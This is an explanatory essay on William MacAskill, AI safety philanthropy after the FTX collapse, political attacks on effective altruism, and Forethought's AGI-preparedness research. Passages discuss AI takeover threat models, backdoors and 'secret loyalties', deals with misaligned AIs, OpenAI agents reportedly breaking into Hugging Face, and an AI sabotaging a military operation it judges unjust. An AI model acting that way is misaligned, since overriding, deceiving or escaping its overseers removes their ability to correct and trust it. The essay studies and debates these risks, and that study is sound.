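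*Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022) reports that MacAskill and the rest of the FTX Future Fund team resigned on 10 November 2022. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. In their resignation letter, MacAskill and four colleagues wrote that the fund would probably be unable to honour many grants it had promised. Bankman-Fried is serving a 25-year sentence for fraud.

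MacAskill said on Twitter that Bankman-Fried had deceived him, and described his "utter rage" at the harm and his "self-hatred" for falling for the deception. He argued that anyone who commits fraud has abandoned the movement's principles, and quoted his own and Toby Ord's earlier warnings against doing harm for a good cause. Kahn points out that those warnings rested partly on the damage bad publicity would do, which is a weak deterrent for someone who expects to get away with it. Moskovitz wrote, more bluntly than MacAskill, that effective altruism had either encouraged Bankman-Fried's behaviour or given him a convenient excuse for it, and that either was bad.

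Some people had warned about Bankman-Fried earlier. Former employees of his trading firm, Alameda Research, wrote in comments on the letter that a group of staff had left in 2018, unhappy with his leadership. One said they had heard that leaders in effective altruism were told at the time. Another commenter had privately warned colleagues that Bankman-Fried was dishonest, yet their organisation, Lightcone, had accepted a Future Fund grant. They reasoned that taking his money left more of the better donors' money for others. None of these people said they had expected fraud on this scale.

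The bankruptcy then forced recipients to return many grants made after 11 August 2022. According to ABI's summary of a Reuters report, some university researchers never got the money the fund had promised, and others tried to repay grants before a court could order them to. The administrators of the FTX estate considered reclaiming the Center for AI Safety's $6.5 million. Effective Ventures, then the parent body of 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism, paid the estate $26,786,503, which, according to *EV updates*, equalled everything it had received from FTX in 2022. An independent investigation found no evidence that Effective Ventures' staff or leaders had known of the fraud.

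The estate also sold FTX's Anthropic shares in 2024 for more than $880 million, according to Fortune (2025), which helped to repay customers.

For AI safety, the lost future grants probably mattered more than the reclaimed ones. The Future Fund had spent about $32 million on the field in roughly six months. By the same count, Open Philanthropy spent $46 million in all of 2023, so the Future Fund might have become the field's largest donor. The fund's staff thought other funders would have paid for the best projects that the staff had found themselves. But they said they would not have heard of most of the regrantors' projects, so the collapse may have hurt newcomers and small groups most.

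### Moskovitz and Tuna's money

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, began without MacAskill. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2007, two years before MacAskill and Ord started Giving What We Can. Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Tuna set up their foundation, Good Ventures, in 2011, and its partnership with GiveWell grew into Open Philanthropy. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

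Most of the documented links between MacAskill and Open Philanthropy are grants that helped fund organisations he helped to start, including the Global Priorities Institute. His writing may have influenced Open Philanthropy's staff, but nothing suggests that he brought in the donors or chose the AI grants.

The organisations MacAskill co-founded have raised much smaller sums for the field. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* estimates that members of Giving What We Can give about $1 million a year to AI safety. The Long-Term Future Fund, which began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, had spent about $10 million on AI safety by around 2023. Its median grant was $25,000, and about 40% of its income in 2022 came from Open Philanthropy.

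Coefficient's spending has grown about sixfold in two years. In Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking gives these totals for technical AI safety, security and field-building:

| Year | Committed |
|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million |
| 2025 | $351 million |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion (expected) |

Other counts differ because they include different spending. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* puts Open Philanthropy's 2024 spending at $63.6 million, using public grants and a narrower definition of AI safety. A broader count of public grants for 2025 gives about $400 million.

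In August 2026 Coefficient committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they are misaligned, is to receive more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is to receive $68 million over three years.

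Coefficient is hurrying because its staff think transformative AI may arrive within a few years. They also expect new donors, and want organisations that can use the money well to exist before the money arrives. Coefficient has cut back on approvals, so a typical grant now needs active agreement from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman got an initial $10 million for a new institute 12 days after the first conversation.

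AI safety is now short of people to give the money away. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) guesses that 30 to 60 people worldwide do this work. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* says that Coefficient also advises dozens of other AI safety funders, some of which have billions to give. A few dozen people therefore decide much of what the field works on, and a mistaken view they share could affect most of the field's work.

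### Other funders in 2026

The table compares Coefficient with the next four largest funders as of August 2026. Most of the figures are best guesses from public information.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Where the 2026 figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Its own forecast |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Estimate: first half of the year, doubled |
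| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | Estimate from its grants so far and its plans across all causes |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | Its stated plan |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Midpoint of its planned range, $20–40 million |

Including smaller funders, the 2026 total is about $1.8 billion, although this counts some money twice because funders also give through one another. Coefficient's share falls from roughly three-quarters in 2025 to a little over half in 2026. Of these funders, Longview has the clearest link to MacAskill, who was an adviser in 2022, but that doesn't show that he brought in its recent donors. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

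### Wealth from AI companies

The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Anthropic may soon create many more donors. Anthropic listed on the stock market in autumn 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written in January that all the co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. He also wrote that staff had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company had promised to match.

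Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, as Stan reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026). Berger compares this to four or five more Gates Foundations. The projection comes from a model, assumes that both Anthropic and OpenAI go public, and covers giving to every cause. If a fortieth of that money went to AI safety, it would match what Coefficient expects to spend on the field this year.

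Share prices can fall, and employees may give less than they pledged or prefer other causes. The Future Fund's grantees were also relying on promised money in 2022. Shares in a listed company are much easier to value than Bankman-Fried's fortune was, so fraud on that scale is less likely, but a crash in AI stocks would hit many of the new donors at once.

### Insiders and conflicts of interest

Jacobin accuses effective altruists of mostly funding one another. It reports that nearly $490 million of Coefficient's roughly $840 million in grants in 2025 went to long-term and existential risks, mainly AI safety, compared with about $150 million for global health. It argues that much of the AI money supports a comfortable world of conferences, think tanks and fellowships for people already in the movement. It also argues that AI safety fails the movement's own tests, because nobody has a reliable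 technical plan for safe AI and a field that includes a $1.5 trillion company is not neglected.

The argument about neglect is mistaken because building AI is different from making it safe. Anthropic's valuation reflects the profits investors expect and is weak evidence of how much anyone spends on safety. The lack of a reliable plan is a better objection, but it is also a reason to fund research, and 80,000 Hours never assumed the problem was easy.

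As for who gets the money, Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, replies that narrow technical research makes up much of Coefficient's AI grants, and that many people now join the field because they worry about AI and have no interest in effective altruism. Redwood's chief scientist, for example, helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, which was useful to people well outside the movement. Jacobin's charge fits the Future Fund better, given its grants to the Centre for Effective Altruism and Longview. It also partly applies to fellowships and community-building, where grantmakers and recipients often know each other and outsiders can't easily check the results.

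In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) makes a different complaint, that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI. Time magazine found that many of Anthropic's early staff and funders had close links to effective altruism, although Scribner notes that neither Amodei nor his sister Daniela, the company's president, has identified as an effective altruist.

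New donors will make this problem worse. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth. A group that relies on gifts of Anthropic shares would lose income if it published a finding that made the price fall. It might also hesitate to support a ban on more powerful models, even without pressure from donors.

For now, most of the money comes from Moskovitz and Tuna, whose fortune began with Facebook, and Tallinn's funding priorities include speed limits and off-switches for AI. Donors could also sell their shares soon after a listing, or give through a fund that keeps them out of grant decisions. Either step would weaken the financial incentive, though friendships and shared beliefs would remain. The Lightcone commenter argued that it is fine to take money from people one distrusts, but that argument is weaker here because the grantee's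 job is to judge the donor's company.

### The Trump administration's campaign

Trump's officials attacked effective altruists from the opposite side, as enemies of the AI industry. In mid-September 2026, after several AI leaders had called for slower development, the Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, an under secretary there, called the ideology behind AI safety "pretty dystopian". The Trump adviser David Sacks said groups linked to the movement belonged to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" whose rules would hold America back against its competitors. Trump said AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax".

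Gold (2026) wrote in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* that the posts were part of a wider campaign of pro-AI memes. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that, a week later, Trump's allies were presenting Amodei as the face of AI "doomerism".

The officials are right that effective altruists paid for much of AI safety, and that some of their money supports regulation. Neither fact has any bearing on whether the risk is real. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) describes the attacks as a way to discredit wider public worry before it leads to legislation. Nolan and Forlini cite a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, and suggest the campaign may be backfiring, though one poll can't show that it changed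 anyone's mind.

The philosopher Peter Singer, who helped to launch the movement, replied in October in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (2026). He pointed to $1.4 billion that donors had given through GiveWell and similar evaluators to charities expected to save over 340,000 lives. Those figures concern global health, so they are stronger evidence against the claim that effective altruists don't care about people than against the complaint about AI regulation. Olvera dealt with AI more directly, arguing that people who put the chance of AI wiping out humanity above 50% are a loud minority even within AI safety.

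MacAskill had already made a similar distinction in public. In a review written before the attacks, he called Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its arguments disappointing. He disagrees with their near-certainty of extinction but accepts a more moderate version of the risk, whereas Trump dismisses the risk altogether.

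## Forethought and the case for AGI preparedness, 2024–2026

Since 2024 MacAskill has worked mainly on problems that advanced AI could cause even if it never turns against people. He does this at Forethought, which he founded in mid-2024 with Max Dalton, Tom Davidson and Amrit Sidhu-Brar. They built it from an older organization, the Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research.

The founders call their subject AI macrostrategy, meaning the largest questions about how the world should handle AI. They planned to stay small, write for specialists in think tanks, companies and government, and take up ideas that sound too strange for ordinary politics. Two wealthy donors covered Forethought's costs until about March 2026. Forethought later reported, in the funding appeal *Research on how to navigate the transition to a world with superintelligent AI systems*, that it had raised $5.2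 million in 12 months. Longview and Coefficient Giving recommend Forethought to other donors. Neel Nanda, who gave Forethought a grant from a budget he distributes, wrote that Coefficient could not fund it directly.

Forethought uses "AGI preparedness" to mean working now on the whole range of problems that AGI would bring, beyond aligning AI with human intentions. OpenAI was already using similar language. It set up a Preparedness team in 2023 to assess catastrophic risks from its models, and had an "AGI Readiness" team until October 2024. People who talk about preparing for AGI therefore may not have got the term from MacAskill.

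### How a century could fit into a decade

MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought made the founding argument for AGI preparedness in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). An intelligence explosion is very rapid growth in AI capability once AI does much of the work of AI research. To illustrate the possible effects, they imagine everything discovered between 1925 and 2025 arriving in ten years. The Manhattan Project would start three months before the bombing of Hiroshima, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours. People would still think at their normal speed, so it would be as if technology had kept its real pace but everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

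The argument compares two growth rates. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. For AI, the cost of running a model of given ability falls about tenfold a year, and the supply of chips to run it on grows about 2.5-fold:

> 10 × 2.5 = 25 times as much AI labour each year

MacAskill and Moorhouse say AI research effort is growing 600 times faster than human research effort, comparing annual growth of 2,400% with 4%. Comparing doubling times gives a ratio of about 80, since human research effort doubles roughly every 18 years and AI research effort in under three months. Once AI does as much research as people do, total research effort will grow at roughly AI's rate. They think this parity is likely within two decades and possible well within one.

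They use a standard economic model to estimate how fast research effort would have to grow to fit a century of progress into a decade. The model includes two kinds of diminishing returns: discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, and people working at the same time duplicate each other's efforts. They find that effort would have to increase about 600-fold over the decade, nearly doubling every year. A simple sum gives a similar result. Effort that starts at one unit and grows by 4% a year adds up to about 1,240 units over a century, and effort that doubles every year adds up to about 1,020 in a decade. If duplication were so severe that doubling the number of researchers raised output by only 40%, effort would have to nearly triple every year, a 50,000-fold increase overall.

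| After AI matches human research | Conservative scenario | Aggressive scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | No growth | 2× a year |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 2.5× a year | 5× a year |
| Computing power for running AI | 2× a year | 2.5× a year |
| AI research effort | 5× a year | 25× a year |
| Total over ten years | 10 million-fold | 100 trillion-fold |

A later passage of the paper gives the conservative total as ten billion, but fivefold annual growth for ten years comes to about ten million. MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, and ten million is still roughly a thousand times that.

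With so much room for error, the exact growth rates matter less than whether thinking can substitute for laboratory work. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that a century of progress is an average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could supply it even if medicine stood still. This answer defends their headline claim but weakens the conclusions they want to draw from it, because bioweapons, drone armies and asteroid mines all need physical work. They also argue that robots will eventually build the factories that make more robots, but they expect this "industrial explosion" to start fairly gradually.

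The aggressive scenario also depends on AI improving its own software fast enough to make progress self-sustaining. That requires each doubling of research effort to at least double the software's performance. Serhat, a commenter on Forethought's funding appeal, pointed out that Forethought's estimate for computer vision ranges from 0.8 to 2.4 doublings of performance per doubling of effort, which spans the threshold of 1. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance of a self-sustaining loop at roughly even. MacAskill's own best guess is a fairly muted three to five years' worth of AI progress in the first year after AI fully automates AI research, with a 10–20% chance of much more.

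AI has since advanced about as fast as they expected. They cited a trend in which the length of the machine-learning tasks that AI could complete doubled every seven months, which implies an eightfold rise between March 2025 and December 2026. By then AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI had solved famous open problems in mathematics. They had predicted the fastest gains in mathematics and computing. The century-in-a-decade claim is still untested because it applies only once AI matches the whole of human research.

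### The grand challenges

MacAskill and Moorhouse use "grand challenges" to mean developments whose handling would significantly change the value of present and future lives. The table lists their challenges beside the closest entries on 80,000 Hours' problem list as of September 2026.

| Grand challenge | Example | Closest 80,000 Hours entry |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | Misaligned systems overpower people | Loss of control (1st) |
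| Concentration of power | A leader commands a perfectly loyal robot army | Extreme power concentration (2nd) |
| Destructive technologies | New pathogens, insect-sized drones, far larger nuclear arsenals | Engineered pandemics (3rd), great power conflict (4th) |
| Value lock-in | A regime stores its ideology in AIs that never waver | None of its own |
| Digital minds | Owners design AIs that may be conscious to enjoy servitude | Moral status of digital minds (emerging) |
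| Space | One country claims most of the Solar System's resources | Space governance (emerging) |
| Competitive pressure | Reckless countries outgrow careful ones | Gradual disempowerment (emerging) |
| Damage to public reasoning | AI argues persuasively for any falsehood | AI-enhanced decision making (emerging) |
| Abundance | A few owners keep nearly all the new wealth | None |

They add "unknown unknowns", since nobody in 1925 could have foreseen most of what the next century brought.

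Solving one problem can make another worse. Merging all AGI development into a single project would reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety, but would give whoever ran it enormous power. Letting AIs own property might give them less reason to rebel but more resources if they did. If every copy of an AI had a vote, whichever AI copied itself fastest would win elections.

### What can wait for aligned AI

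An obvious response is to solve alignment and then ask a superintelligence to handle everything else. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems, including most preparation for advanced nanotechnology. They think people should start now if any of these conditions holds:

- The problem will arrive before there is AI good enough to solve it.
- The opportunity to act will close before then.
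- Early work would bring AI's help forward, improve it or give more people access to it.

Concentration of power easily meets the first condition. A small group could use moderately capable AI to seize a country, and would then control any superintelligence built later.

Early action is harder to justify for space governance. Settling other star systems will probably come late, when very capable AI could advise on it, so the first condition is mostly unmet. The argument for acting now rests on the second. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on space by about 2027, and the last big treaty has lasted nearly 60 years almost unchanged. Rules on asteroid mining could set precedents for activity farther out in space. Countries may also agree more readily now than after one has pulled ahead, because a government that doesn't know who will win would generally prefer a guaranteed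 20% of the resources to a 20% chance of all of them.

Early claims to star systems matter because they might be permanent. By the paper's estimate, launching ten billion one-kilogram probes at 99% of the speed of light would take less energy than the Sun gives off in a minute, and settlers could probably defend a star system easily. So the two propose a temporary rule that nobody sends missions beyond the Solar System without broad international consent. This would allow time to consult better AI, which also introduces the third condition.

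The weak point is enforcement, because a country with overwhelming technology could ignore the treaty. A clear legal breach might, however, prompt other countries to intervene while they still could. A year later, MacAskill and Moorhouse ranked possible projects and were much less confident that space governance is important right now than they were about the other projects. Forethought was then running a six-month fellowship with three full-time scholars, partly to find out whether it is.

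### The 2026 agenda

In March 2026 MacAskill and Moorhouse published *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence*, which ranks eight things that people could set up, roughly by how much the two like them:

1. An independent body to test the character of AI models
2. Training data and tests to make AI better at large strategic questions
3. Checks for sabotage and hidden backdoors in AI models
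4. A broker for deals with AIs that might be misaligned
5. AI tools that improve public reasoning, such as records of how often pundits are right
6. AI tools for negotiating and for verifying agreements
7. A think tank on space governance
8. A coalition of AI researchers who would refuse to work for companies that cross agreed red lines

If the coalition is worth having, it is urgent, because researchers will lose their bargaining power once AI can do their jobs. MacAskill's earlier shortlist, in *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, included a system of rights for AIs. The later list has no separate project for this, though deals would give some AIs income.

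In *The importance of AI character*, MacAskill and Davidson (2026) define character as the stable dispositions that shape how an AI behaves in ethically significant situations. In one example, a general planning a coup tells an AI to build a new regiment of AIs that are loyal only to him and able to break the law. An AI that obeys the law but has no rule against creating AIs that don't does as he asks, while another AI refuses and reports him.

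They take seriously the objection that competition and users' instructions will leave companies little choice about their AIs' character. A company whose AI lectures its customers may lose them, and a determined user can often get round an AI's scruples. But constitutional crises are too rare for the market to reward or punish an AI's behaviour in them, so a company could improve that behaviour at almost no cost. This is the best part of their case. The claim that an AI adviser's character would change ordinary decisions is weaker, and they concede that people would still decide, for instance, how much computing power to spend on alignment.

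Giving AIs ethical motives could also backfire. MacAskill and Davidson describe a scenario in which an AI of exemplary character sabotages a military operation it reasonably thinks is unjust, and the government replaces it with a competitor's obedient model. They favour agreeing on rules for such cases in advance with everyone who has the power to overturn them, an approach they call "compromise alignment". In a February 2026 interview with Wiblin, MacAskill said he wants AIs to have some broadly acceptable social motives, placing them somewhere between a tool like a hammer and an agent that pursues its own goals.

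In the same interview, MacAskill proposed paying misaligned AIs to admit that they are misaligned, rather than attempt a takeover that might well fail. If such an AI values resources in direct proportion to their amount, it would value a 50% chance of controlling a world worth $1 quadrillion at $500 trillion, more than anyone could offer. He therefore wants developers to train AIs to be risk-averse, so that they prefer a modest guaranteed payment to a gamble.

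Mild risk aversion wouldn't be enough. An AI whose satisfaction rose with the square root of its wealth would still want $250 trillion. An AI would accept $1 million only if further wealth became almost worthless to it after the first few million. It would also have to believe the offer, even though it couldn't enforce the contract in court and might suspect a test. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) adds that leaving humans in charge is risky for an AI too, since they might build a rival. As AIs grow stronger, seizing power could become the cautious choice. Deals therefore look most useful for a short period and with fairly weak AIs, which is roughly when MacAskill would use them.

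MacAskill calls a good goal after superintelligence "viatopia", which Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines as an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future. He thinks aiming directly at a utopia is a mistake, because past utopias look dreadful to later generations. In his view, fixing problems one at a time, which he calls protopianism, gives no way to prioritize when many arrive at once. A viatopia would keep many futures open and have things that are useful whatever people later decide they want, such as wealth, knowledge, peace and a very low risk of catastrophe.

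MacAskill criticizes protopianism for offering no way to decide whether to speed AI up for cures and abundance or slow it down for safety. So far viatopia doesn't offer one either, since he lists both abundance and safety as part of it and hasn't said how to trade them off.

His January 2026 proposals for an international AGI project led by democracies involve a similar conflict. Some readers on Twitter called the idea dystopian because the project would have to shut out its competitors. MacAskill told Wiblin there was "a huge tension" between the project and his fear of concentrated power. He argues mainly that it would be better than one run by the United States alone, because five democracies are unlikely to all turn authoritarian and each would want AIs that refuse to help with a coup.

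In *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (Forethought, October 2026), MacAskill and Mia Taylor discussed spending charitable money on AI labour during the intelligence explosion. This recalls MacAskill's earlier case for patient giving, but with a wait of years instead of centuries. They also suggested that wealthy donors delegate much of their giving. The world has only a few dozen AI safety grantmakers, so this could concentrate decisions even further unless many more people become grantmakers.

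### Who has taken up the ideas

The best-documented influence is on 80,000 Hours. Forethought reports that 80,000 Hours named its research as one of the main influences on the new problem ranking, and 80,000 Hours lists Forethought among its sources. Consistent with this, 80,000 Hours added AI-enabled power grabs near the top of its list two months after Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* in April 2025. It also warned of "secret loyalties", AIs that covertly serve whoever controls them, a danger the paper describes. Hadshar then wrote 80,000 Hours' profile of extreme power concentration. In *New 80k problem profile* she calls it an interim overview and says people who worry about the problem disagree over whether company bosses, heads of state or economic forces are the main threat.

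MacAskill personally contributed less to this than the table of grand challenges suggests. His colleagues wrote the coups paper. Loss of control and pandemics had been priorities since 2016, and 80,000 Hours had already written about stable totalitarianism, digital minds and gradual disempowerment. His paper with Moorhouse probably did the most to present these as parts of one problem, and Forethought says it highlighted many of the emerging challenges now on the list.

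Forethought also says that it advises staff at AI companies and that its research led Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, to create the Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund. It made these claims while asking for money. Ethan Perez, an AI safety researcher, wrote in the comments that Forethought had been among the biggest influences on his work and had raised research areas he hadn't considered. Nanda thought the coups work had been "somewhat influential" but said he had read little of Forethought's output. Serhat asked what independently verifiable result would show that the research was reducing risk, a fair question that can't be answered with podcast views or citations.

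The character paper's similarities to Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec, which set out how the companies want their models to behave, are weaker evidence of the paper's influence. MacAskill and Davidson open the paper by crediting those documents with drawing attention to AI character, so some of the influence ran from the companies to Forethought. The paper has reached some people outside effective altruism through Davidson's discussion of it for a legal audience on Lawfare's *Tom Davidson on the Importance of AI Character*.

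### Would misaligned AI make the rest irrelevant?

Researchers at MIRI think the whole agenda addresses the wrong problem, because if a misaligned superintelligence takes over, it won't matter what treaty governs asteroids or which rights digital minds have. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that it wouldn't matter in that case, but they disagree with MIRI about how likely a takeover is. If preparing for the other challenges helps only when AI doesn't take over, it is worth 19 times as much at a 5% risk of takeover as at 95%.

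Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI, argued for the high end in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which responds to MacAskill's 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. His central point is that developers can test an AI only while it is too weak to take over, but their methods have to work once it is strong enough. By then the AI will have options that nobody trained it for, and the mix of drives that used to produce good behaviour may produce something else. He argues that asking AIs to solve alignment first won't help, because an AI clever enough to do that is probably clever enough to notice that its goals differ from ours. He adds that companies are racing and fix each failure only well enough to carry on.

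MacAskill had written in the review that a global ban was extremely unlikely, might let lagging developers catch up if it was badly implemented, and distracted people from more practical measures. In his answer to Bensinger, he put the risk of AI takeover at 1–10%, but said his general approach was consistent with a risk of up to 40%. He recommended "everything and the kitchen sink", meaning many technical and political measures that each help a little, including ways to slow the intelligence explosion. Bensinger said current alignment work was insufficient, and MacAskill asked how anyone could be sure enough of this to conclude that only a worldwide halt would make a difference. He also described failing to persuade a potential donor who could have doubled philanthropic spending on AI safety, because the donor thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI. MacAskill guessed that this was partly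 due to an article by Yudkowsky in Time.

Under the LessWrong copy of *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, one commenter asked how many small measures could add up to delaying AGI by decades, or to an AGI that doesn't kill everyone. That is a good question if a delay of decades is necessary, but that is the point in dispute. Bensinger gives strong reasons to think the risk is serious, but not to think catastrophe is nearly certain. Near-certainty would require every combination of alignment research, monitoring and delay short of a ban to fail.

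MacAskill and Bensinger disagree less in practice than their argument suggests. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research told Bensinger that MacAskill considers the AI companies reckless and a rush to superintelligence extremely dangerous. Bensinger admitted being overconfident about MacAskill's views and concluded that the two seemed to agree on much of what MIRI cares about most, including monitoring computing power and the value, in principle, of slowing down. They still differ on timing. MacAskill leans slightly towards faster AI progress now, because he thinks an intelligence explosion that starts while chips are scarce would be slower and give society more warning. Someone who thinks alignment is decades away would see faster progress now as wasting time needed to solve it.

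Much of the 2026 agenda would be useful even if MIRI is right about the danger. Checks for backdoors, deals with early AIs and a coalition of researchers willing to walk out are all relevant to AI takeover, and tools for verifying agreements would help enforce a ban. MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that a human power grab is likely to come before an AI takeover, since AI could seize power more easily with the help of people who already have some. The MIRI objection does much more to weaken the case for work on space governance and viatopia, which matter only if humans are still in control.
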